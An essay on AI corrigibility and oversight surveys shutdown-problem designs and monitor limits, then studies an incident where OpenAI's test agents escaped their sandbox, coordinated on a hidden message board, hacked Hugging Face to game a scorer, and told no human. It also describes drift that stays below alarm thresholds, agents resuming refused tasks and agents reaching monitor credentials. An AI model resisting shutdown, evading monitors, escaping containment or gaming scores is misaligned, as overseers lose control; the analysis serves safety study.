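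Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off has a value of 0. If the robot waits for the person to decide, a person who never errs will allow the good action and block the bad one, so waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best by waiting and not disabling its off-switch, because the person's choice gives it information it lacks.

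If the person chooses wrongly with probability *e*, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.4 × *e* × 10 = 6 − 10*e*. This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the robot expects a higher error rate, it does better to bypass the person.

The limit depends on how sure the robot is. If it thinks the action has a probability *p* of being good, and *p* is more than one half, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*. Waiting is better only while *e* is less than 1 − *p*, so the robot defers as long as it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

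| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting for an error-free person | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Someone who is wrong one time in ten can stop the robot in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. An agent that keeps learning what people want will move toward the last rows even if nothing goes wrong, and an overconfident agent will reach them sooner.

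Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more forgiving model, in which people err mainly when little is at stake, and found the same pattern. When the robot is certain, waiting is its best choice only if the person is perfectly rational. They did not think a robot should always defer, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But an agent with a low enough opinion of its overseers' judgment wouldn't defer to them either.

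Developers can't simply make an agent as unsure as possible about what people want, because an agent with no idea what they want is useless. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, strengthening the agent's incentive to defer eventually reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Ordinary training may also remove the uncertainty. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) ran 1,000 simulations in which agents learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy choices. The agent that kept only a single best estimate, as a standard neural network does, never deferred to the person. They also criticised the usual way of collecting human judgements for training, which makes raters pick one of two answers even when they can't rank them. Such forced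 choices vary from one occasion to the next, which makes a perfectly rational person look erratic and so not worth deferring to.

The design also assumes that the agent can get further information only from the person's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that an agent with another source might disable its off switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself. The agent's uncertainty also doesn't help when the programmers got the underlying goal wrong. Soares and colleagues imagined an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are unhappy. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

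People most need an off-switch when the programmers have made a mistake in specifying the system. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) therefore argues for a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify, and which works even if the rest of the system is badly specified. The agent would need a small incentive to keep the module and no incentive to damage or ignore it.

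### Compensating the agent for being shut down

An older proposal, utility indifference, would make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong suggested it, and Soares and colleagues worked out a version. Their agent follows its normal goal until someone presses the button, and then follows a second goal of shutting down. The value of the second goal is hard to set. The agent will try to prevent a press if shutting down scores too low, and will try to cause one if it scores too high, perhaps by doing enough harm to alarm its programmers.

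The proposal adds a correction so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not someone presses the shutdown button. If it expects 10 from carrying on and 3 from shutting down, pressing the button gives it an extra 7. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent shuts down after a press, and that beforehand it won't give up any utility to change the chance of one.

They also found two serious faults. Suppose the agent is writing software for the machines on a building site, and making them halt safely when someone presses the agent's shutdown button would take a little extra work. The agent won't do that work, because the correction makes up for anything it would lose through a bad shutdown, so the effort brings it no benefit. When the button was pressed, the agent would stop but the machines it had started would carry on, which fails the fourth requirement of corrigibility.

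The other fault is that, before a press, the agent behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose the agent can watch a coin toss that is worth 10 to it if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching is worth 5 on average. Suppose it could also build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the agent values the unpressed case at 10, and the correction gives it 10 in the pressed case as well. It therefore builds the arm. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit itself to something destructive after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

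Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might fix the coin problem. They were less hopeful about the building site problem, because the balancing itself causes it. *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, posted on an online forum, proves more generally that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a form of indifference to shutdown with sensible choices between actions that leave the chance of shutdown unchanged.

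### Learning that ignores interruptions

Even an agent with no plan to resist may learn to avoid interruptions. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) observes that "installing a kill switch is no technical challenge". The hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid being switched off.

The problem arises in reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to favour the actions that bring the most reward. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, gave the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. Half the time it rains, and someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside to protect it, so it receives nothing. A trip outside therefore brings an average of 0.5, less than the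 reward for sorting. These interruptions teach the robot to stay indoors, even though its operators wanted it to fetch the boxes.

Whether a robot learns to avoid being interrupted depends on a detail of its learning rule. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of each action in each situation and revise that estimate after every step. Q-learning adds the reward just received to the estimated value of the best action available next, even if a person then forces the robot to do something else. Sarsa uses the value of the action the robot actually takes next, including a forced one, so every interruption lowers its estimate of the actions that led to it.

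Orseau and Armstrong proved that the Q-learning algorithm is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as though nobody will interrupt it again. The Sarsa algorithm isn't, but a small change makes it so. When someone interrupts the agent, the changed algorithm revises its estimate using an action the agent would have chosen for itself. Orseau and Armstrong also proved that a version of the property is possible even for an idealised agent that could learn to do well in any predictable environment, though no computer could run such an agent.

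The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, which constant interruptions could prevent. The button therefore has to fail some of the time early in training, and the chance that a press works then rises towards certainty. Operators could accept this more easily in a simulation than in a real warehouse.

Orseau and Armstrong couldn't say whether policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action, can be made safe in the same way. Developers mostly use these methods when they apply reinforcement learning to language models. The theorems also cover only what an agent learns from its own interruptions, but a language model has already learned about off-switches from its training text before anyone interrupts it.

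An agent that acts as though no interruption will come also won't prepare for one. Orseau and Armstrong left open how to design an agent that knows it will be interrupted every night at 2 a.m. and leaves its work in good order beforehand.

### No preference about when the run ends

Thornley proved that a useful agent with complete preferences will usually have some preference about when it shuts down. Thornley proposes giving up completeness, so that the agent would have preferences only between runs of the same length. Between runs of different lengths it would have a preferential gap, meaning that it prefers neither but is not exactly indifferent. For example, a small pay rise in one of two jobs would settle the choice for someone exactly indifferent between them, but someone with a preferential gap would still be undecided.

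The fact-finding agent in Thornley's example would still prefer discovering five facts to discovering four in a long run. But it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, however many facts it discovered in each, so it would have no reason to give anything up to hasten or delay its shutdown.

Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave like this, in work that Thorstad describes. The agents collected coins on a small grid and could step on a button that made the game last longer. The training reward, called "discounted reward for same-length histories", was smaller when an agent repeated an earlier choice of game length. Cullen and colleagues then gave each agent two scores.

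Neutrality measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the possible run lengths. If *P*(*l*) is the probability that a run has length *l*, neutrality is the sum over all lengths of −*P*(*l*) log₂ *P*(*l*). With two possible lengths, an agent that picks each half the time scores 1, one that splits its choices 90 to 10 scores 0.47, and one that always picks the same length scores 0. Usefulness compares the coins an agent collects with the most it could have collected in a run of that length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

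Thorstad argues that the usefulness score doesn't reflect a drawback of neutral agents. In one example, a game lasts two steps unless the agent uses the button to add three more. An agent with standard training uses it and collects both coins. A neutral agent uses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer game held a thousand coins. Thorstad compares the neutral agent to someone who doesn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. That person ignores the fact that not paying makes jail more likely, just as the neutral agent ignores its power to lengthen the game. Cullen and colleagues accept that their score differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

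Part of this loss is intended. An agent should pass up coins it could get only by prolonging the run, so that people can decide when the run ends. The loss is harder to accept where staying in operation is part of the job. An agent that monitors a hospital's freezers ought to renew an expiring software licence that it needs to keep running, but a perfectly neutral agent would have no reason to.

The design also leaves the agent free to gather influence within a run. Between two runs of the same length, it prefers the one that achieves more, and more money or wider access will often help. Such an agent wouldn't resist being stopped, but by the time anyone wanted to stop it, it might have made itself very hard to do without.

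### Giving the stop command absolute priority

A more direct approach is to rank obeying a stop command above everything else. Benavoli and colleagues start with an agent that gets a fixed bonus for shutting down when commanded to and for staying on otherwise. The bonus has to depend on the command, because if shutting down always earned it, the agent would try to get itself shut down.

No finite bonus for obeying a stop order is large enough for every case. Suppose the bonus is 50 and disobeying lets the agent complete tasks worth 10 each. With four tasks left, the agent would gain 40 by disobeying and lose 50, so it stops. With six left, it would gain 60, so it carries on. If the bonus is infinite, every obedient choice has the same infinite value, and the agent has no basis for preferring good work to bad.

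The proposed solution is a lexicographic ranking. The agent first compares its options by whether they obey a command to stop, and compares them by how well they do the task only if they tie. No amount of unfinished work can then outweigh a command to stop, and the agent can still do its work well when nobody has given one.

Absolute priority suits some rules better than others. Driving a car always carries a small risk of killing someone, so an agent that gave absolute priority to "do not kill" might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues argue that a command to shut down is much clearer, provided that the people and systems around the agent can handle the shutdown. For example, a pilot can take over when someone switches off an aircraft's autopilot. Soares and colleagues were less sure that "shut down" has a clear meaning. Halting every machine on a building site at once could endanger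 people nearby, but taking everything apart safely could require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

Benavoli and colleagues leave open how to build such a ranking into a real system. They also warn that an agent may not learn it from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record whether the person had ordered a stop, the agent will learn whichever choice was more common.

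The design also governs only how the agent responds to a command, not what it does beforehand to make a command more or less likely. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out time, and that an agent might give something up now to be able to manipulate the button later.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) deals with this by adding a separate rule to the ranking. The agent must obey commands and must also leave its own prediction of how likely a shutdown is to succeed unchanged. This rule covers more of what Soares and colleagues asked for, but its strength depends on how well the agent predicts. The paper also proves that corrigibility and benefit to people are logically independent, so an agent can accept every correction and still do harm if the people correcting it choose badly.

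### An agent that wants to be switched off

Conitzer proposes giving an agent the main goal of being shut down and the secondary goal of doing useful work. While the agent is too weak to reach its off-switch, it does the work. If it becomes more capable than its developers expected, it will reach the switch and use it.

The agent runs inside two sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, one within the other. Developers make the outer one as strong as they can. They make the inner one deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry them is enough to get out of it, and they put the shutdown button just outside it. Developers worried about an agent that can manipulate people, for example, might include puzzles about what other people are thinking, which would be easier than manipulating a real person. Solving them would open the way to the button. Of the designs here, only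 this one makes skill at influencing people a reason for shutdown in itself.

Conitzer lists many ways in which an agent that wants to be shut down could go wrong. It might destroy a great deal while shutting itself down, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stayed off. It might neglect its work to look for a way to shut itself down. It might also work well for years, until people couldn't do without it, and then find a way.

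He gives an informal proof that the method would prevent dangerous AI, and spells out what it has to assume:

- Developers have foreseen every dangerous ability and provided a way to the button that requires less.
- Abilities grow gradually enough that developers test an agent that can reach the button before they build a dangerous one.
- That agent does press the button, and at once.
- Developers then immediately stop creating stronger AI.

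The last of these depends on people and may be the hardest to guarantee. A company whose product keeps switching itself off has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Conitzer warns that the safety valve becomes pointless if developers do this without first learning why the agent got out. He sees the same weakness in designs that leave shutdown to an overseer, who may be unable to judge the agent or unwilling to give up the benefits of running it.

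### What developers say they train for

The leading companies write a description of how their language models should behave, and train the models towards it. They don't build the models around an explicit formula for what to value.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec makes faithfulness to what people intend the basis for everything else, within fixed limits and under human oversight. It tells the model to normally treat an instruction as the best evidence of what someone values. This is close to the reasoning in the off-switch game, and by itself it would have the same weakness, because a model that is confident enough can set evidence aside. Preventing this therefore depends heavily on the requirement of human oversight.

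Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is intended to avoid that weakness. Under it, Claude should place a very high priority on not undermining people's ability to correct, retrain or shut down AI systems, and this priority isn't meant to depend on Claude doubting its own judgement. Claude may object to a stop, and may decline work it finds wrong, but it shouldn't resist by lying, sabotage or escape. Claude is meant to weigh most of its priorities together, but a few acts are forbidden outright, including clearly and substantially undermining Anthropic's oversight. This prohibition resembles the absolute priority that Benavoli and colleagues recommend.

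The best available measurements suggest that the training mostly works for plain requests to stop. In tests by Biyani and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 almost always complied when they could verify the request. Both models came out before OpenAI revised its Model Spec, so the results can't show the revision's effect. The tests also cover only part of corrigibility, and don't measure whether an agent would report a broken off-switch or make sure that the programs it starts will stop when the agent stops.

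An earlier result gives some reason for caution about written priorities. Developers put standing instructions in a system prompt, which is supposed to outrank what the user types. Benavoli and colleagues point out that in the 2025 shutdown tests by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, most models resisted more when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message. If the models had followed the intended ranking, the system prompt should have worked at least as well. Perez concludes that engineers have made real progress on shutdown resistance but have "stopped short of a robust solution", which is a good reason to keep controls outside the model as well.

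### Obeying the wrong person

An agent can also be too willing to obey. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Natalie Shapira and colleagues describe an agent that took orders from a stranger after he changed his display name. The agent relied on the name to identify him, but anyone can choose a display name.

Most of the designs above assume that stop orders come from someone entitled to give them. The off-switch game has only one human in it, and Benavoli's agent receives a command that is genuine by definition. An agent that gives absolute priority to stop orders without checking them would also obey an impostor. Orseau and Armstrong, however, wrote that they didn't want just anyone to be able to interrupt the agent, and suggested a digitally signed message as one way to trigger an interruption.

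A signature lets the agent check that an order came from someone who holds a particular secret key. Without one, the agent has to guess who sent the order, and as Biyani and colleagues found, it may obey impostors or ignore its own operator. Training a model to be more trusting or more suspicious would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other.

The proof of authority an AI system requires for an order should depend on how much harm a false order could do. A prankster who pauses a wholesaler's purchasing agent loses the firm an afternoon's orders, but one who persuades the agent to hand over its credentials could lose the firm far more. The wholesaler might therefore let any employee pause the agent, but require a signed order to restart it, delete its records or change who is in charge of it. This wouldn't suit an agent that guards a network against intruders, because an intruder would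 begin by pausing it. That agent needs a signed order even for a pause, and the people on duty need to be able to sign quickly.

A signature on an order proves only that someone used the right key. An agent that manages a firm's accounts and passwords may be able to reach that key, and could then sign orders itself or lock out the people who are supposed to give them. The firm has to keep the key where the agent can't access it.

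## Noticing a problem in time: alarms, false alarms and the people on watch

Even if an AI system accepts every order to stop, someone has to notice that it needs stopping. A company with many agents can't have people read everything the agents do, so it relies on a monitor. This program scores each session (one agent's work on one job) and raises an alarm when the score is high. People then review the alarms and decide what to do.

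### Rare misconduct and false alarms

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents run a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. Its monitor catches 95% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. On an average day it will flag nine or ten dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. If each alarm takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 1,670 hours of review a day, or more than 200 people working eight-hour shifts.

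Only about one alarm in 1,050 is real, although the monitor is right about 99% of all sessions. Let *p* be the share of sessions that are dangerous, *c* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* the share of harmless sessions that it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real is then

*pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, nearly everything depends on *f*. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would find one more dangerous session every two days and leave the workload almost unchanged. Lowering the false alarm rate makes a much larger difference:

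| Harmless sessions flagged | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% | 1,670 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% | 18 hours |
| 0.001% | 10 | 49% | 3 hours |

A company can lower the false alarm rate by making the monitor less sensitive, but the monitor will then miss more dangerous sessions. The company can also run a second, more expensive check on every alarm before a person sees it. If the second check catches 90% of the dangerous sessions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 109 alarms a day remain, which take 18 hours to review, and roughly one more dangerous session is missed each day. This works only if the two checks make different mistakes, and two monitors built on similar AI models may both accept the same clever excuse.

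A company that lacks the staff time to review every alarm will leave most of them unread. With 200 hours a day, its staff could read 1,200 alarms and would find about one of the ten dangerous sessions. Reading the highest-scoring alarms first might help, but a skilled system's misconduct is unlikely to be among them. The 95% catch rate would also have come from tests on known kinds of misconduct, and an agent that seeks influence in new or respectable-looking ways could be much more likely to go undetected.

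### Gradual drift

A monitor that judges one action at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. *SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with a team. The agent searches the customer records, reads some emails, saves a working file and sends the team the result, which still contains customers' raw data. Each step is a normal part of the job, but together they leak private information.

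Dhodapkar and Pishori built a monitor that keeps a running record of the most sensitive data an agent has seen, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules convert this record into one of five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. They used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often an agent at each level moves to each of the others at its next step.

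An agent at the safe level, for example, has a 32% chance of moving to mild and a 14% chance of moving to elevated. The chance of a violation at the next step is 13% from mild and 7% from elevated. The chance that a safe agent commits a violation within two steps is therefore 0.32 × 0.13 + 0.14 × 0.07, or about 5%. The monitor extends this calculation over more steps, using separate figures for each type of task, and raises an alarm when the chance passes a set limit.

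In a test on 72 further runs, the monitor flagged 94.7% of the violations, an average of 3.7 steps before they happened, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught only 52.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. Also showing it the three most recent actions raised its catch rate to 57.9% and its false alarm rate to 47.1%.

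These results are encouraging but come from a small test. All the runs used one model, Claude Sonnet, on simulated office and computing tasks. With so few runs, the true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 83% and the false alarm rate as high as 27%. The monitor can detect that an agent has sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent removed the data first, so some of the "violations" may have been harmless. The runs were also labelled using the same kind of rules that the monitor uses, so the monitor was partly predicting its own labels.

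Much of the monitor's success may also come from knowing the type of task. Every run of the communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80% of the data-handling runs, compared with 3% to 4% of the runs in system administration and code debugging. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task, without watching the agent, would have done about as well as the monitor. Across all 357 runs, it would have caught 97% of the violations and wrongly flagged 12% of the safe runs.

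More than half of the test runs contained a violation, so about nine alarms in ten were real. If the same monitor were used on the million sessions in the earlier example, it would raise about 118,000 alarms a day, and only about one in 12,000 would be real. It might still be useful for automatically pausing an agent before a risky step, since the check takes less than a thousandth of a millisecond. A warning of 3.7 steps gives a person very little time, because an agent can take that many steps in under a minute.

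Drift can also begin after an agent has refused a task. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that recognised a malicious request and refused it in writing, but later began to carry it out. The software around them treated the refusal as text and let the planning continue. Because the task was still unfinished, the agents returned to it, often through harmless-looking steps such as inspecting files. An overseer who had read only the refusal would have thought the task had ended. The remedy is for the software to end the task when the agent refuses.

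Gradual change over weeks or months can shift the standard people use to judge it. Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing agent moves two percentage points of the firm's trade each week to suppliers that deal only with the agent. If the firm's monitor compares each week with the last and raises an alarm at a change of five points, the alarm will never go off, and after 20 weeks the agent will control 40% of the trade. A monitor that compared each week with a fixed starting point would raise an alarm in the third week. The firm would have to keep that starting point somewhere the agent couldn't change it, and avoid updating it every time someone explained away the latest difference.

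### The people on watch

Reviewing alarms is tedious, and people are bad at spotting things that rarely appear. In the million-session example, a reviewer who handled 48 alarms in a shift would see a real one about once every 22 shifts. In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock-like dial for occasional double jumps of its hand. They missed noticeably more of the jumps after the first half-hour. If tired reviewers dismissed a fifth of the real alarms, the system as a whole would have a catch rate of 76%, compared with 95% for the monitor alone.

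People also tend to trust a machine that is usually right, which psychologists call automation bias. In a 1999 study by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people doing a simulated flying task with a reliable but imperfect automated aid were worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events the aid failed to point out, and followed its advice even when other instruments showed it was wrong. Overseers could come to trust a good AI agent in the same way, so a skilled influence-seeker would have a strong reason to perform well most of the time.

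Laws and official policies often assume that an overseer will correct a machine's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Worse, the promise of oversight can make a faulty system seem acceptable, and lets the agency and its supplier blame the person who was supposed to catch the error. Green proposed requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt a system.

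We now have some evidence, mostly from programmers, of how people oversee AI agents. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user to approve each action or can act without asking. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user). Many people seem to move from checking every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of Claude Code's requests for permission.

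To measure oversight properly, someone has to plant requests that ought to be refused and count how many get through. A 93% approval rate doesn't prove that people were careless, since most of the requests were probably fine. Programmers often interrupt an agent just to change the plan, so a higher rate of interruption doesn't prove that they were alert to danger either. Airports test baggage screeners by occasionally inserting a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray pictures, which measures the screeners' attention and also gives them something to find. A company could plant known cases of misconduct among its monitor's alarms for the same reasons.

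Even someone who sees a clear warning may carry on. Airlines set limits on speed, height and other conditions for a landing approach, and tell pilots to break off and try again if the aircraft is outside them near the ground. A study for the Flight Safety Foundation, an aviation safety body, found that crews broke off only about 3% of these unstable approaches. The pilots were trained, had the authority to break off, and had a rule for when to do it. But most unstable approaches still end in a safe landing, after which ignoring the rule seems to have been the right decision. An operator who lets a suspicious agent finish its work and finds no harm done will likewise conclude that it was right to ignore the warning.

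A stop button doesn't guarantee that anyone will press it. Perez describes an accident on 27 February 2026 at Davis station, on Boston's transit system, in which a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his neck. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes. Two of them pulled at him briefly, but nobody pressed the marked stop button beside them until a transit employee arrived. The man died ten days later. The danger was visible, the button needed no expertise and anyone was allowed to use it. Such inaction is unusual, since bystanders step in during about nine in ten public conflicts, according to research Perez cites. But the overseer of an AI agent has a harder task than those riders, because the danger is less visible and stopping the agent may cost the company money.

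### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had working alarms and staff on call to answer them, but its agents still broke into another company. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, in an environment meant to be sealed off from the internet, with some safeguards switched off so that the tests would show the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but agents found ways to leave messages for one another and to get out of the environment. Some of them attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

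| Date | What people could see | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a hacking test and the message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
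| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a shared software service | OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | A rebuilt service was running with the known faults closed | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face detected an intruder in its systems | Hugging Face shut the intruder out, while OpenAI remained unaware |
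| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | OpenAI investigated and began shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and recognised that its own agents were probably responsible |

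Before any of the alarms, two employees had emailed OpenAI executives to say that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees said that no extra security followed. This account comes from unnamed employees, although the newspaper had seen the messages.

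The alert of 27 June was the best chance to prevent the attack. It came the day after agents gained administrator access to the shared service, and two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's systems. The responders correctly traced it to the test, rather than dismissing it as a false alarm, and saw that agents were using a message board to help them move through the network. But they misjudged what this meant, probably in part because a hacking test gives an innocent explanation for almost anything that looks like hacking. The monitoring tool could show that agents were doing something unusual, but someone still had to ask whether it was part of the test.

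On 5 July, OpenAI stopped part of the activity and repaired the service. It removed the shared credentials and fixed the faults that the agents had used, as a security team would after any break-in. But the incident-response leaders did not yet grasp the importance of the message board or of agents working together, so the agents running after the restart on 7 July had the same habits. Some had learned to use such a board during training, and deleting the old one did not remove the habit. Early on 8 July, agents were on the open internet again, and later that day they set up a new board.

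OpenAI did not learn that its own agents were behind the attack until a week after it ended. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials it had found, and learned that Hugging Face already had, because the attacker had used them. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate. That conclusion is fair for July, when agents broke into another company without OpenAI noticing, but it doesn't explain May or June, when people had seen some of the warning signs.

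Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that by 19 July, agents inside OpenAI's systems were able to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool. An agent that could switch off the sensors or feed them false data might have prevented the next alarm. The report doesn't suggest that any agent tried, but a company should keep both its alarms and the key used to sign stop orders out of reach of the systems it monitors.

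OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It has since expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning and set rules for when responders must pause a test. It calculates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. That would have been an improvement, but this was an easy test because the monitor's designers had already studied the incident. The monitor's value also depends on how many harmless runs it flags. And a day's notice would have helped only if the people who received the alert had decided differently from their colleagues in June.

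The incident doesn't show how OpenAI's public products behave, because the tests ran without the safeguards used for customers and the model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype. In OpenAI's later experiments, adding the instructions and software from one of its public coding products cut attempts to break into systems outside the task to less than 1% of their earlier rate. But OpenAI chose to run the tests without those protections. Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, argue that calling the agents "rogue" draws attention away from such choices. They worry that the word could mislead the official investigations, which by November included inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general. The timeline gives them some support, because managers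 or staff had at least three chances to change course before 11 July.

### How Hugging Face stopped the attack

Hugging Face had less information than OpenAI but acted sooner. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security signals from everyday noise exposed the intrusion by connecting several of those signals. The company did not know whose agents had broken in, but it closed the faults that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

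The response was still slow compared with the attack. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems at 16:07 UTC on 11 July, and within 13 hours they had administrator access to several groups of machines. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), the consultancy noze's summary of Hugging Face's later and fuller account, puts their last action at 14:14 on 13 July, about 46 hours after the first command and after the security team had cut network access. Several of Hugging Face's tools had picked up signs of the attack, but nobody had escalated or connected those signs quickly enough, and it was a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

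Luck may have helped as well. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reviewed the agents' records on OpenAI's premises. They found that many of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped at the same moment, at about 01:30 on 12 July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They think some outside process probably ended those runs unexpectedly. The attack had lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, some of which mistook their loss of access for a technical fault and decided to wait.

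Working out what had happened was harder than cutting off access. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes the company's observation that AI attackers increase "the volume of evidence defenders must interpret". Hugging Face used AI to read the records, and finished in hours what it thought would normally take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they didn't distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out. It then switched to a model it could run on its own computers. A security team that hasn't arranged such a model beforehand could lose time during an attack.

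### What the agents wanted

The agents were mainly trying to get a passing score. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of those were probably impossible. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93% were among these 198. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to find out how to fool the scorer.

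About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. An AI-assisted review of 100 that joined during the busiest hour classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 66 as also interested more broadly in gaining shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, much of the behaviour was influence-seeking as a means to an end. The agents gathered access that might be useful later, but there is no sign that they wanted power for its own sake.

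Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, but none told a human. In about 1,300 transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases of an agent considering it. One decided that reporting wasn't its job, and others could see no easy way to do it. Developers could give agents a simple way to report misconduct by other agents and train them to use it. Until they do, having many AI agents present makes it no more likely that a person will hear of a problem.

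### Why later systems may give fewer warnings

The agents in this incident left many signs of what they were doing. They overloaded a service until it failed, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and wrote out their plans in reasoning that OpenAI could read afterwards. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack "a major warning shot" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last one.

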